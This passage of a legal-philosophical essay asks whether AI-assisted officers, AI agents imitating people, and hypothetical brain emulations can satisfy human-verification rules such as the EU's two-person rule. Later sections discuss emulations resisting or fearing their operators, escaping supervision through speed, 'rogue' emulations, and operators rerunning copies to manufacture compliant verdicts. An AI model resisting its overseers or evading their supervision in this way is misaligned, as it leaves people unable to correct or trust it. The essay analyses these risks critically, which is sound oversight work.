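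Noll's objection comes from the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply this rule, someone has to imagine the harm and weigh civilian lives against a military gain, although the two have no common unit. Noll doubts that anyone can do this subconsciously in a fraction of a second. A superior could review each target before the weapon fired, but the review would use up the time the weapon had saved.

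The published article, *Weaponising neurotechnology*, adds in its abstract that the law presupposes thinking that happens in one human being and is tied to language. Here Noll worries about experiments that pooled the brain signals of several people looking at satellite images. The group did better than individuals, but nobody in it was conscious of the whole judgment. The same design would defeat the two-person rule, because if software merged two officers' signals into a single answer, neither officer would have verified the match separately.

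Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, replies that Noll asks too much of language, because soldiers under fire don't argue the law through in words either. He distinguishes two designs. With an *active* BCI, the soldier sees a target, decides to fire, and gives the command by imagining pressing a button. Koecke considers this lawful because it differs little from other remote-controlled weapons. With a *reactive* BCI, the computer shows the soldier images at intervals of 200 to 500 milliseconds and fires when his brain responds to one of them. The soldier understands the system, chooses when to use it and can leave it at any time, but Koecke considers this design unlawful because the soldier can't veto an individual shot.

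Koecke rejects the idea that testing could replace the veto. Under that proposal, researchers would compare a soldier's subconscious responses in simulations with his own later judgments, and trust the responses if the two nearly always agreed. Koecke argues that the law requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation, and that letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious precaution. On this view, the reactive design could at best spare civilians as well as the active one does. Koecke also denies that a ban would put an army at a disadvantage, since it would bind the enemy too. This last claim is the weakest part of the argument, because an army under attack can't count on the enemy to obey the ban.

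It is uncertain how soon weapons could fire on a subconscious signal. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, says the United States and China are already field-testing BCIs. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, expects armed forces to be increasingly able to adopt neurotechnology in the near future. But a field test of a BCI need not involve such a weapon, or any weapon at all.

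Noll's dilemma is much less severe where a few seconds don't matter. A police force could flash candidate matches at an officer every 300 milliseconds, or 200 a minute, and record which ones her brain responded to. She could then study those few properly, and the force would keep most of the time saved. Only the second stage would count as verification, because she wouldn't have judged anything in the first.

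### Deciding whether the answer was hers

It would be better to judge these cases by whether the user knew what she was deciding, whether the output depended on her reasons, whether she had time to reconsider, and whether she could have refused. Counting electrodes or bits would sort them badly. The president's veto easily meets all four conditions. The soldier with a reactive BCI fails because he is not aware of deciding on the particular shot and has no time to refuse it. The officer whose copilot turns every rejection into a confirmation knows exactly what she wants and has good reasons, but her reasons make no difference to what is recorded.

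After the decoder produces an answer, the screen should show the officer what the system is about to record, and nothing should happen until she approves it. Since she may have to approve it through the same unreliable decoder, the system could prompt her twice and act only if the two readings agree. If the decoder is right 80 percent of the time, both readings will be right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent. In the other 32 percent the readings disagree, and the system prompts her again. About 6 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong, instead of 20 percent. Requiring three matching readings reduces this to about 1.5 percent.

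These figures assume that the errors are independent. Repetition wouldn't correct for a biased copilot, because it would make the same mistake each time. She needs a separate way to object, such as an eye movement that the copilot doesn't interpret. The system should also treat silence as a refusal, so that a loose connection can't confirm a match.

Other officers should meet the same standard, and one who makes a hurried click fails it too. But if a BCI user fails, the cause may be a particular decoder or setting. Her employer should therefore let her try again with different equipment before concluding that she can't do the job, as disability law may already require.

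## Applying the rule to people who decide with AI

An officer who uses software to check face matches, and perhaps asks a chatbot to help interpret a poor photograph, is clearly a natural person. But if these programs do most of the reasoning, she may not really have made the decision recorded under her name.

Some philosophers would say that a program she relies on heavily enough is part of her mind, so its verdict is hers. The EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view when it treated a program's output as the decision, even though a separate organisation acted on it afterwards.

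### When a tool is part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to choose it. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a future brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would call the implant's work part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except that the button works outside her skull. They conclude that a process we would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens elsewhere.

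Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to visit the museum too, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks there. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

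Four features make Otto's case convincing to Clark and Chalmers. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily find what he needs in it, he accepts what he finds automatically, and he consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it. They are unsure whether a belief requires that earlier endorsement. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, unless someone was unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them. Quite a few people now rely on and trust chatbots in roughly that way.

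The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close connection to a thinking thing doesn't make something part of it. A pianist's playing depends on her piano at every moment, but the piano is not part of the pianist. They also hold that ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on their meaning, whereas thoughts don't depend on agreement. Another critic, Brie Gertler, finds the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about processes. Farkas points out in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* that one version of the thesis is only that the physical basis of a mental feature could be located outside the body. Someone could accept that, and so accept an artificial neuron that worked by radio from a shelf, but still deny that a notebook works enough like a memory to be part of the mind.

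Erler and Müller apply the idea to AI by imagining Theodore, who always carries an AI moral adviser and accepts its advice without hesitation. If the adviser is part of his mind, then Theodore himself is reasoning about ethics whenever the adviser does. They note that this defence depends on a controversial thesis, and they put more weight on the fact that users can examine an adviser's reasons and overrule it.

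### If the software were part of the officer

If the thesis is true and the matching software is part of the officer's mind, then the software's verdict is already hers. A rule meant to put a person between the software and an arrest would be satisfied as soon as the software finished. The problem is worse because one condition for counting a tool as part of a mind is that its user accepts its output automatically, which Article 14 calls automation bias and warns overseers against. The less she questions the software, the better it meets this condition and the less useful her check becomes.

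A drafter can resist this conclusion without refuting Clark and Chalmers. Otto's notebook contains facts he has already accepted, whereas the officer has never considered the software's result for a new face. The Tetris argument doesn't require her to have accepted the result beforehand, so it might still make the software part of her thinking. But then, if both officers use the same program, it is part of both their minds, and they have hardly verified the match separately.

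Clark and Chalmers also suggest that some of a person's beliefs might be in her secretary or accountant. A minister may rely on her secretary's memory for nearly everything she knows about a file, but he can sign an order in her place only if the law on delegation allows it. Lawyers can therefore ask who had the power to decide and who used it without settling where her mind ends.

### Finding the step that settles the outcome

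SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

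The GDPR limits solely automated decisions, so it mattered whether the decision was the lender's refusal or the credit score behind it. An employee might have made the refusal, in which case the limit might not apply, but no human had produced the score. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. It held that producing a score is itself a decision where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, so the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies.

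The court wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the law by dividing the work between them. If only the bank had counted as deciding, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges accepted the referring court's description of lenders as relying strongly on scores. So the judgment shows the legal consequences of heavy reliance but gives little guidance on how to prove it.

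A drafter can apply the principle from the case without a theory of the mind, by finding the step after which the outcome hardly ever changes and checking whether a human took it. If officers confirmed almost every match, the software would seem to have taken that step. But the officers might also have confirmed so many because the software was nearly always right. To tell whether people are deferring to the software or agreeing with it, one has to look at what they do when it is wrong.

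### What people do with AI advice

In three preregistered experiments, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) tested 1,372 people on an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. They got about 46 percent of answers right without AI, 71 percent when the chatbot was right and 31 percent when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot made participants more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

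These were puzzles designed to mislead, and the participants weren't doing their own jobs. But professionals can be misled too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical questions, both with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When its answer came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent otherwise. The supporting citations weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the answers may explain part of this. Still, it suggests that making the software cite its sources, an obvious safeguard, could weaken the human check.

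People also reject good advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they were about 11 percentage points less accurate than they would have been by always accepting the advice. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

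*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of software that reads lung tissue slides, reports that adopting the software's errors harmed pathologists' accuracy in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. The software was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so its mistakes misled the pathologists about one time in ten, which is still far better than the puzzle-solvers did.

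The form in which people receive AI advice seems to matter. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people on the 46 questions the model had got right, but did not significantly help them on the 76 it had got wrong. Giving people part of the problem to solve, without showing them the model's answers, did not produce the same imbalance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice discouraged people from admitting uncertainty even when the advice was wrong, though the experimenters had chosen questions that the AI would almost always get wrong.

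A police force could therefore have each officer record her own view, including "I can't tell", before she sees the software's confidence score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues for combining independent human and AI judgments instead of having one advise the other. That might be more accurate, but under the two-person rule both officers would still have to confirm the match, whatever the combined verdict.

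### Committing in advance to defer

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that we should often stop asking people to oversee AI. He argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI's advice less when it would help them most. He thinks decision-makers who recognise their own limits should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would not be able to resist the Sirens. If they don't, he thinks other people may make the commitment for them.

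The overrides in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* support his argument, as do the randomised medical trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which physicians who used GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. But his argument works only where the AI is more reliable than the person overruling it, and someone has to establish that for the cases in question. Software that has done well on passport photographs may do badly on images from railway cameras at night.

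One reply is to defer to the AI in most cases but watch for signs that it has gone wrong. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes checkpoints at which people look for evidence that the system is mistaken or working outside its domain. Himmelreich could answer that people are bad at noticing such evidence. Perhaps they are when they look at one case at a time, but an officer who can't tell two faces apart may well notice that a camera has been knocked out of position, or that most of the false matches come from one station.

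Another difficulty is that a police force might defer to its software for years, whereas Odysseus had only to sail past the Sirens. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising work that AI now does for them. Officers who always deferred would gradually lose the skill to recognise when to stop. A force could reduce the problem by having officers judge some matches without the software.

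Odysseus also bound only himself, whereas an officer who commits to defer to the software exposes the suspect to its errors, and the suspect hasn't agreed to that. If a police chief orders her to defer, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the software makes the decision, even if she signs off on it. Article 14(5) requires matches to be verified, and an officer who has promised to confirm every match before seeing it has not verified any of them. Himmelreich's argument is therefore a reason to change such a rule if its only purpose is accuracy, but it doesn't show how to comply with one.

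### A place in the process and an effect on the result

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what would happen without the person. A human is *in* the loop if the process cannot go ahead without her, as when a program waits for someone's approval before it acts. She is *on* the loop if the process would run without her but she can stop or change it, as when a program gives someone ten seconds to veto before it acts.

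The officers under Article 14(5) are gates, people who must click "approve" every time. Baum and Laux argue that proper oversight is done by a switch, someone who stands outside the process and corrects it, whereas a gate is part of the process. They think an attentive switch may protect people better than a gate who approves everything. One person can do both jobs, but then she is checking a process she helps to run, and they recommend having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions.

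Baum and Laux also ask whether a person could have reached the same judgment without the machine. A judge who reads a computer's estimate of the risk of reoffending can still form her own opinion from the case. They call this *complementary* intelligence. A surgeon wearing a display that marks the edges of a tumour under healthy tissue sees something she couldn't otherwise see, so the content of her judgment depends on the machine. They call this *hybrid* intelligence and draw on Clark and Chalmers to explain it. But they treat this dependence as a danger for oversight, because an overseer needs a way to assess the system that doesn't come from the system itself.

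A police officer comparing two original photographs can form her own view. If software has sharpened a blurred face for her, it may have estimated some of the detail she relies on, and she can't tell which parts, even by studying the image carefully, so she should be able to see the original.

Neither classification shows whether a person's involvement is effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. An officer whose superior punishes every rejection might lack such intentions, even with excellent training. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, show that labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A quality inspector on an automated production line may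 be seen as supervising the line from outside or as part of a larger system that includes both. A police force could likewise describe its officers either way without changing what they do.

### Twenty overrides in a thousand cases

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 matches and 50 of them are wrong. An officer reviews all 1,000 and overrides the software 20 times, correctly in 15 cases.

| | Software right: 950 | Software wrong: 50 |
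|---|---|---|
| Officer confirms: 980 | 945 correct | 35 false matches remain |
| Officer rejects: 20 | 5 new errors | 15 errors corrected |

She leaves 40 errors where the software alone would have left 50, which raises accuracy from 95 to 96 percent, though she still misses 70 percent of the false matches. She can't have done this by guessing, because 20 matches chosen at random would include only one false match on average. Committing in advance to defer to the software would have been a mistake here, unless letting a wanted person go is more than three times as bad as confirming a match against the wrong person.

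The 20 rejections were plainly her decisions, because she changed the outcome. The record doesn't show how she reached the 980 confirmations. One officer might study every pair of faces and form her own view before looking at the software's score. Another might open only the 40 matches with the lowest scores and confirm the other 960 unseen. If both reject the same 20, their records are identical, although the first has verified 1,000 matches and the second only 40.

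The officer's agreement rate is no better as evidence. She agreed with the software 98 percent of the time, which resembles the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, but even a perfect officer would have agreed 95 percent of the time, because the software was right that often. The share of false matches she stopped, 30 percent, is more informative. But calculating it requires knowing which 50 matches were false, and a police force may learn this only much later or not at all.

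The first officer's influence on the confirmed matches is also hard to measure. If she would have confirmed the 945 true matches without the software, her judgment was sufficient to confirm them even though she changed nothing. The second officer usually exercised no judgment of their own.

### Agents that imitate a person

A company could train an AI agent on a person's messages and past decisions and let it act in her name. Unlike an emulation, such an agent copies her behaviour without reproducing her brain. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported building agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents predicted those people's answers to a social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

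Close agreement can mislead here too. The officer in the example confirmed 980 of 1,000 matches, so a program that confirmed everything would agree with her 98 percent of the time and never catch a false match. A much better imitation would reproduce her 15 correct rejections, but it would also miss the 35 mistakes she missed. If she became more careful after a wrongful arrest, the imitation would keep deciding as she used to until someone retrained it.

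The extended mind thesis gives little support for treating such an agent's verdicts as hers. Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas the agent would produce verdicts about faces she had never seen. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of how people oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) observe that anyone who gives an agent goals also gives it room to decide how to pursue them. Small mistakes can then spread through many systems because agents act quickly.

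She could limit the agent in advance, for example by forbidding it to confirm any match below a certain score. Baum and Laux count setting and revising such limits as a form of human control that shapes the range of possible decisions without settling any particular one. This may be enough for an agent that answers routine letters, but it can't satisfy Article 14(5), which requires two people to verify the identification itself.

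American practice treats signing a document as separate from deciding to sign it. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president may have a subordinate put the presidential signature on a bill, for example with an autopen (a signing machine), but must personally decide to sign. Likewise, an officer could have an agent file her confirmation, but she would still have to compare the faces herself first.

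## Applying the rule to whole brain emulations

An AI agent that imitates a person can fail in ways that an emulation would not. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain state. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The report calls a model that only matches a brain's outputs a *simulation*, and reserves *emulation* for one that also reproduces what causes those outputs inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail.

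Nobody has emulated a human brain, and existing laws would probably class an emulation as an AI system. Working out how a human-decision rule would apply to one is still useful, because such rules rely on unstated facts about people. For example, the two-person rule in Article 14(5) works partly because the officers cannot be copied.

### From a brain to a program

The basic plan comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software would line up the images and trace the neurons through them, and people would correct its mistakes. This would produce a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Engineers would then write a program that simulates how each mapped neuron responds to its inputs,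 and link the program to a real or simulated body.

A connectome doesn't show how strongly or how quickly one neuron affects another, or how the connections change as an animal learns. Researchers also need recordings from living brains, and nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to pick out individual signals. According to the project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, more than limits in computers or algorithms.

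Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Mapping a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the first roundworm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. One projection shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

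Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues find that newer AI methods make so many fewer errors that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. The summary says insect emulations could arrive within the decade, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human one as "likely a few decades away". Because this kind of mapping destroys the brain, the first officer to be emulated will probably no longer be alive.

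### What the fruit-fly simulations reproduced

In 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). The virtual fly walks to food by taste, stops to clean imaginary dust off its antennae, and eats. The company's own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system than the announcement did. Engineers chose by hand which brain signals would affect the body, and controllers already trained to imitate the walking of real flies turned those signals into steps. Vision had little influence on what the fly did, and hunger, hormones and learning were mostly missing.

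After another fly connectome came out, hobbyists posted videos of it playing computer games. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the creator of the *Beat Saber* video said the fly had learned only one track.

Two preprints from late 2026 disagree about how much the wiring can do without training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a network of 172,433 neurons into a simulated body and kept its settings at values published by other researchers. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, it reached 18 percent. This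 looked like good evidence that the fly's own wiring guided it to the odours.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt Minnick and colleagues' simulation and reached a different conclusion. A hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, and the brain model affected this rule only through a single number for how attractive the smell was. With the rule switched off, the fly did no better than one that wandered at random. Shuffling the brain model's connections cut the number from 1.50 to 0.15, which explains why the shuffled fly did badly. With the number fixed at 1, the intact fly found 23.5 of the 32 sources on average and a shuffled one found 22.9. The rebuild was not exact, since its intact fly found 22.8 sources when the number was not fixed and the original found 30.25. But Minnick and colleagues describe turning that depends on the same output of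 the brain model, so the explanation is plausible.

Muñoz Arias also simulated a female and a male fly, and some of their behaviour came from the wiring alone. Sugar made both flies extend their mouthparts, and a leg pushed back when the experimenter pushed it. Neither fly walked on six legs in a coordinated way or stayed upright in the air without an engineered controller.

An emulated police officer could have similar defects. Her brain model might supply only a single number, such as a general level of suspicion, to a face-matching program that engineers had placed between the model and the police record. Shuffling the model's connections would not by itself expose this, because a shuffle could change the number and make the verdicts worse, as it did with the fly's navigation. An examiner would also have to shuffle the connections while holding the number fixed. If the verdicts then hardly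 changed, the number would be almost all that her brain model contributed. Gaps in the scan could also give her faults that the original officer never had. In the simulated female fly, the neurons of the left eye and its visual centre were largely unlabelled, and a turning pattern could steer the fly only to the right. An emulated officer with a similar gap might overlook differences on one side of a face.

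### Whether the emulation is the officer

Even if engineers solve these problems, and an emulation of the officer remembers her training and judges faces as she would, the emulation passes the continuity test only if it is the same individual who was born as a human child.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives arguments for and against surviving an upload in *Uploading* (2014). If the officer survives every step of a month-by-month replacement of her neurons, she survives the whole process. Surgeons could shorten the months to minutes, and there is no obvious speed at which she would stop surviving, so perhaps she would survive a sudden replacement too. But if a scan left her unharmed, the emulation would seem to be somebody else. Destroying her brain during the scan would change nothing about the emulation, so it would still be somebody else. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people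 could survive gradual uploading, but much less sure about sudden uploading.

Eric Olson holds in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism, which lasts as long as its life functions continue. On this view, having the officer's memories is neither necessary nor sufficient for being her. A scan transfers information but not the organism, so the emulation would be a new thing that falsely believed it had once been a child. The officer might survive a gradual replacement of her neurons, because her organism would go on living throughout. She would not survive if engineers then copied the program from her artificial brain onto a computer and disposed of her body.

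In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines surgeons dividing a person's brain and transplanting each half into a different body. Both resulting people remember her life. They can't both be her, because they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. But if only one half had survived, we would say that she had survived, and it is hard to see how the other half surviving too could amount to her death. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is that someone continues her memories, intentions and character, not that this person is identical to her. More than one person can continue them, and to different degrees.

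If the officer has a harmless scan on Monday, both she and the emulation could report for work on Tuesday. On Olson's view she is the human animal, so the emulation is somebody else. Chalmers' pessimistic argument also relies on the thought that the emulation is somebody else. On Parfit's view the emulation has nearly everything that matters about her, but that doesn't create a second appointment. All three views are compatible with leaving her in office and treating the emulation as a new applicant.

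On Friday she dies. For Olson, this leaves her police post vacant. Chalmers' argument from gradual replacement doesn't clearly help the emulation, which ran beside her brain for four days and never replaced it. Parfit would think we already know everything important, which is that the emulation continues her life up to Monday and lacks the days after that. Whether to call it the same person is then a choice about words. One objection to saying that the emulation becomes her when she dies, because it no longer has a rival, is that it would gain her post through an event that changed nothing in it. Until then, it would also have had a reason to want her dead.

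If the scan itself had killed her, there would never have been a rival. Olson's answer would be the same, and Parfit would regard the result as about as good as ordinary survival. Chalmers' two arguments conflict most directly in this case.

A drafter can avoid much of this dispute by providing that an appointment ends at death, even if something of the officer survives, and that an emulation needs a new appointment. Obligations that the officer took on before the scan are harder to settle. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whether an emulation would have to fulfil a contract that only the original had signed. The emulation would remember signing it. If a dying officer had taken a bribe to confirm a match and then arranged to be scanned, there would be nobody to punish on Olson's view, but on Parfit's some blame could pass to the emulation along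 with her intentions.

Tirkey (2026) proposes a framework of "continuity-based" legal personhood for digital identities, including those that outlast the person. Its principles are identity continuity, control over one's information, consent that anticipates future uses, human dignity, and accountability for algorithms. It keeps human personhood separate from AI systems but accepts that a computer's representation of someone may still matter in law. Identity continuity could help a court decide who controls a dead woman's recordings, but it is less useful for deciding who should fill an office, because ten copies could continue her identity equally well.

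### What an emulation has to lose

An emulation that cared about its future could fear punishment, and one that earned wages could compensate a victim. But its operator would control how it experienced any penalty, so a court would have to set the speed at which the emulation runs as well as the length of the sentence. A month's suspension would be no hardship if the operator paused the emulation throughout, because it would notice no gap. If the operator ran it at 1,000 times human speed with nothing to do, it would experience the same month as more than 80 years.

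Copying makes it unclear whom to blame. If an emulation carelessly confirms a match on Monday and its operator copies it on Tuesday, both versions remember making the mistake. Punishing both would double the penalty for one mistake, but punishing only one would let the other off. A copy made on Sunday did nothing wrong, although it would probably have made the same mistake. If the operator restored that copy after the trial, it would go back to making decisions with the same bad habits and no memory of the mistake.

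Reciprocity is harder still, since an emulation has no face for a station camera to misidentify. It may remember having a face and worry about relatives who still have one, but it no longer faces that risk itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument for judges who could themselves be judged would better support having an emulation judge a case about another emulation, such as one accused of copying itself illegally.

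An emulation is also more vulnerable than any officer in one way, because its operator can pause, alter or delete it. Feygin and colleagues ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working because it no longer saw the value of its project. An emulation that resists its operator may therefore risk more than a human officer, who may lose her job for resisting her chief. This doesn't help it pass the test of shared vulnerability, which is meant to make deciders careful about the people they judge, because the threat of deletion would make the emulation careful about its operator instead.

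### Two copies of one reviewer

Much of the appeal of emulation comes from copying. A police force that emulated one excellent reviewer, for example, could run a thousand copies of her. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines the hope that emulation could scale up trusted human thinking during a critical period. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that a digital mind could reproduce as quickly as someone can copy software, while a human child takes many years to grow up.

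It should not use two of them to confirm the same match. If each reviewer misses 1 false match in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same one only 1 time in 10,000. Two identical copies with identical inputs may miss exactly the same ones, in which case the pair misses 1 in 100 and the second copy adds nothing. For cases in between, let *p* be the rate at which each reviewer misses false matches and *r* the correlation between their errors. The chance that both miss is then

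*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00495, or about 1 in 200. Once one reviewer has missed a false match, the other has about an even chance of missing it too. A correlation of 0.1 raises the rate to about 1 in 900, eleven times the rate for independent reviewers. Out of 100,000 false matches, an independent pair would let through 10, a pair with a correlation of 0.1 would let through 109, a pair with a correlation of 0.5, 505, and an identical pair, 1,000.

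Whether copies would make the same mistakes depends on the cause. If the officer can never tell certain brothers apart, neither can any copy of her, and a hundred copies would be no better than one. But if she misses 1 match in 100 through brief lapses of attention, and random noise in the emulation produces the lapses, two copies might err almost independently. Showing them different photographs of the same people would also make their errors more independent. The police force would have to measure the correlation between the copies' errors on known false matches, because knowing that they are copies would not be enough to predict it.

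Emulations of two officers could also share errors if one company had built both. They might use the same model of a neuron and the same software for turning a photograph into signals for the visual system. The rebuilt fly simulation shows why this is a concern, since very different networks found food about equally well once they shared a hand-written rule and the number fed into it.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy in which most workers are emulations, nearly all of them copied from fewer than about a thousand unusually productive people. If police reviewers came from so few originals, one officer's blind spot, or her conscience, could turn up in every station in the country. Ten thousand recent copies of one person would probably all obey an unlawful order or all refuse it, and whoever chose the original would have largely decided which.

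### Choosing whom to emulate

Feygin and colleagues set out a procedure for making that choice. They would take only informed volunteers aged between 21 and 65, and test their intelligence, personality and values. Candidates should care about other people's welfare and have little interest in power. Those who remained would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project allowed, so the researchers could see how they normally behaved. The procedure would exclude the research team and their relatives, people with serious brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses, and anyone convicted of a violent crime.

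They hope to emulate several people from different backgrounds at once, preferably a team of AI safety researchers, so that one rogue emulation would be less dangerous. Some of this caution rests on their claim that an emulation would inevitably become superintelligent, which they give little argument for. But even without that danger, it would be sensible to emulate a varied group of people as police reviewers, because they would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

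The selection would be less useful as a guarantee of good character, because it tests the candidate before the scan, and the emulation may then live for centuries of subjective time or have its values edited. The diagnostic exclusions are also broad enough to rule out someone with well-controlled bipolar disorder, who might be a good police officer. The committee that chose a much-copied original could have more influence over the police than any chief constable, so it would need to answer to the public.

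### A thousand times faster

Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience about 2.7 years in a day. This could improve its decisions, because it would never have to rush them. It could study two faces for what felt like a full day and still answer in a minute and a half.

Its human superiors would find it hard to supervise. If one of them took an hour for lunch, the emulation would be unsupervised for about six weeks of its own time. If it spent a minute of its own time on each match, it could also check 60,000 matches in an ordinary hour, which might be all the matches in a country. Two emulations could then do the work of all the police force's reviewers without any illegal copying, and every suspect would depend on the judgment of the same two minds.

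Speed would also weaken the emulation's connection to the officer. At 1,000 times human speed, after a month it would have lived longer since the scan than most people live in total. On Parfit's view, what matters in survival would fade as her memories and intentions gave way to later ones, and so would any claim to authority based on being her. The operator could prevent this by resetting the emulation to the original scan every evening, but it would lose what it had learned from its mistakes. A drafter could instead set the length of appointments in subjective time and require the emulation to requalify by examination after, say, five of its own years, which at that speed would be roughly every two days.

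### Editing, rerunning and merging

Hanson thinks that brains are so hard to understand that engineers could make only modest improvements to an emulation. But an operator might not need to understand much about the brain to get a compliant reviewer. The operator could make a thousand copies of the emulated officer, change each one at random, test them all on doubtful matches, and keep the one that confirmed most often. Repeating this a few times would produce a reviewer with the officer's memories and manner but very little of her caution.

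The operator might not need to edit anything. Suppose noise in the emulation gives it a 10 percent chance of confirming a doubtful match. If she ran it 22 times from the same starting point, there would be about a 90 percent chance of at least one confirmation, and she could delete the other runs. The surviving emulation would honestly report that it had studied the faces and believed they matched. Hanson's forecast includes short-lived copies, which he calls *spurs*, that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Where spurs were common, the disappearance of most of the runs would not seem strange.

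Nobody knows whether emulations could merge, but if they could, the rule should count minds at the time of the decision. Otherwise an operator could merge ten reviewers into one and claim ten confirmations. If emulations of two different officers each confirmed a match and then merged, their confirmations would count as separate, though only one mind would be left to answer for both. If they merged before looking at the faces, they would count as one reviewer.

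### Comparing the remedies

The remedies in the table deal with different abuses, and none of them is enough alone.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per original | Two copies of one officer confirming the same match | Two originals, or their copies, deciding every case |
| A limit on copies | A few originals filling most posts | One fast emulation doing the work of thousands |
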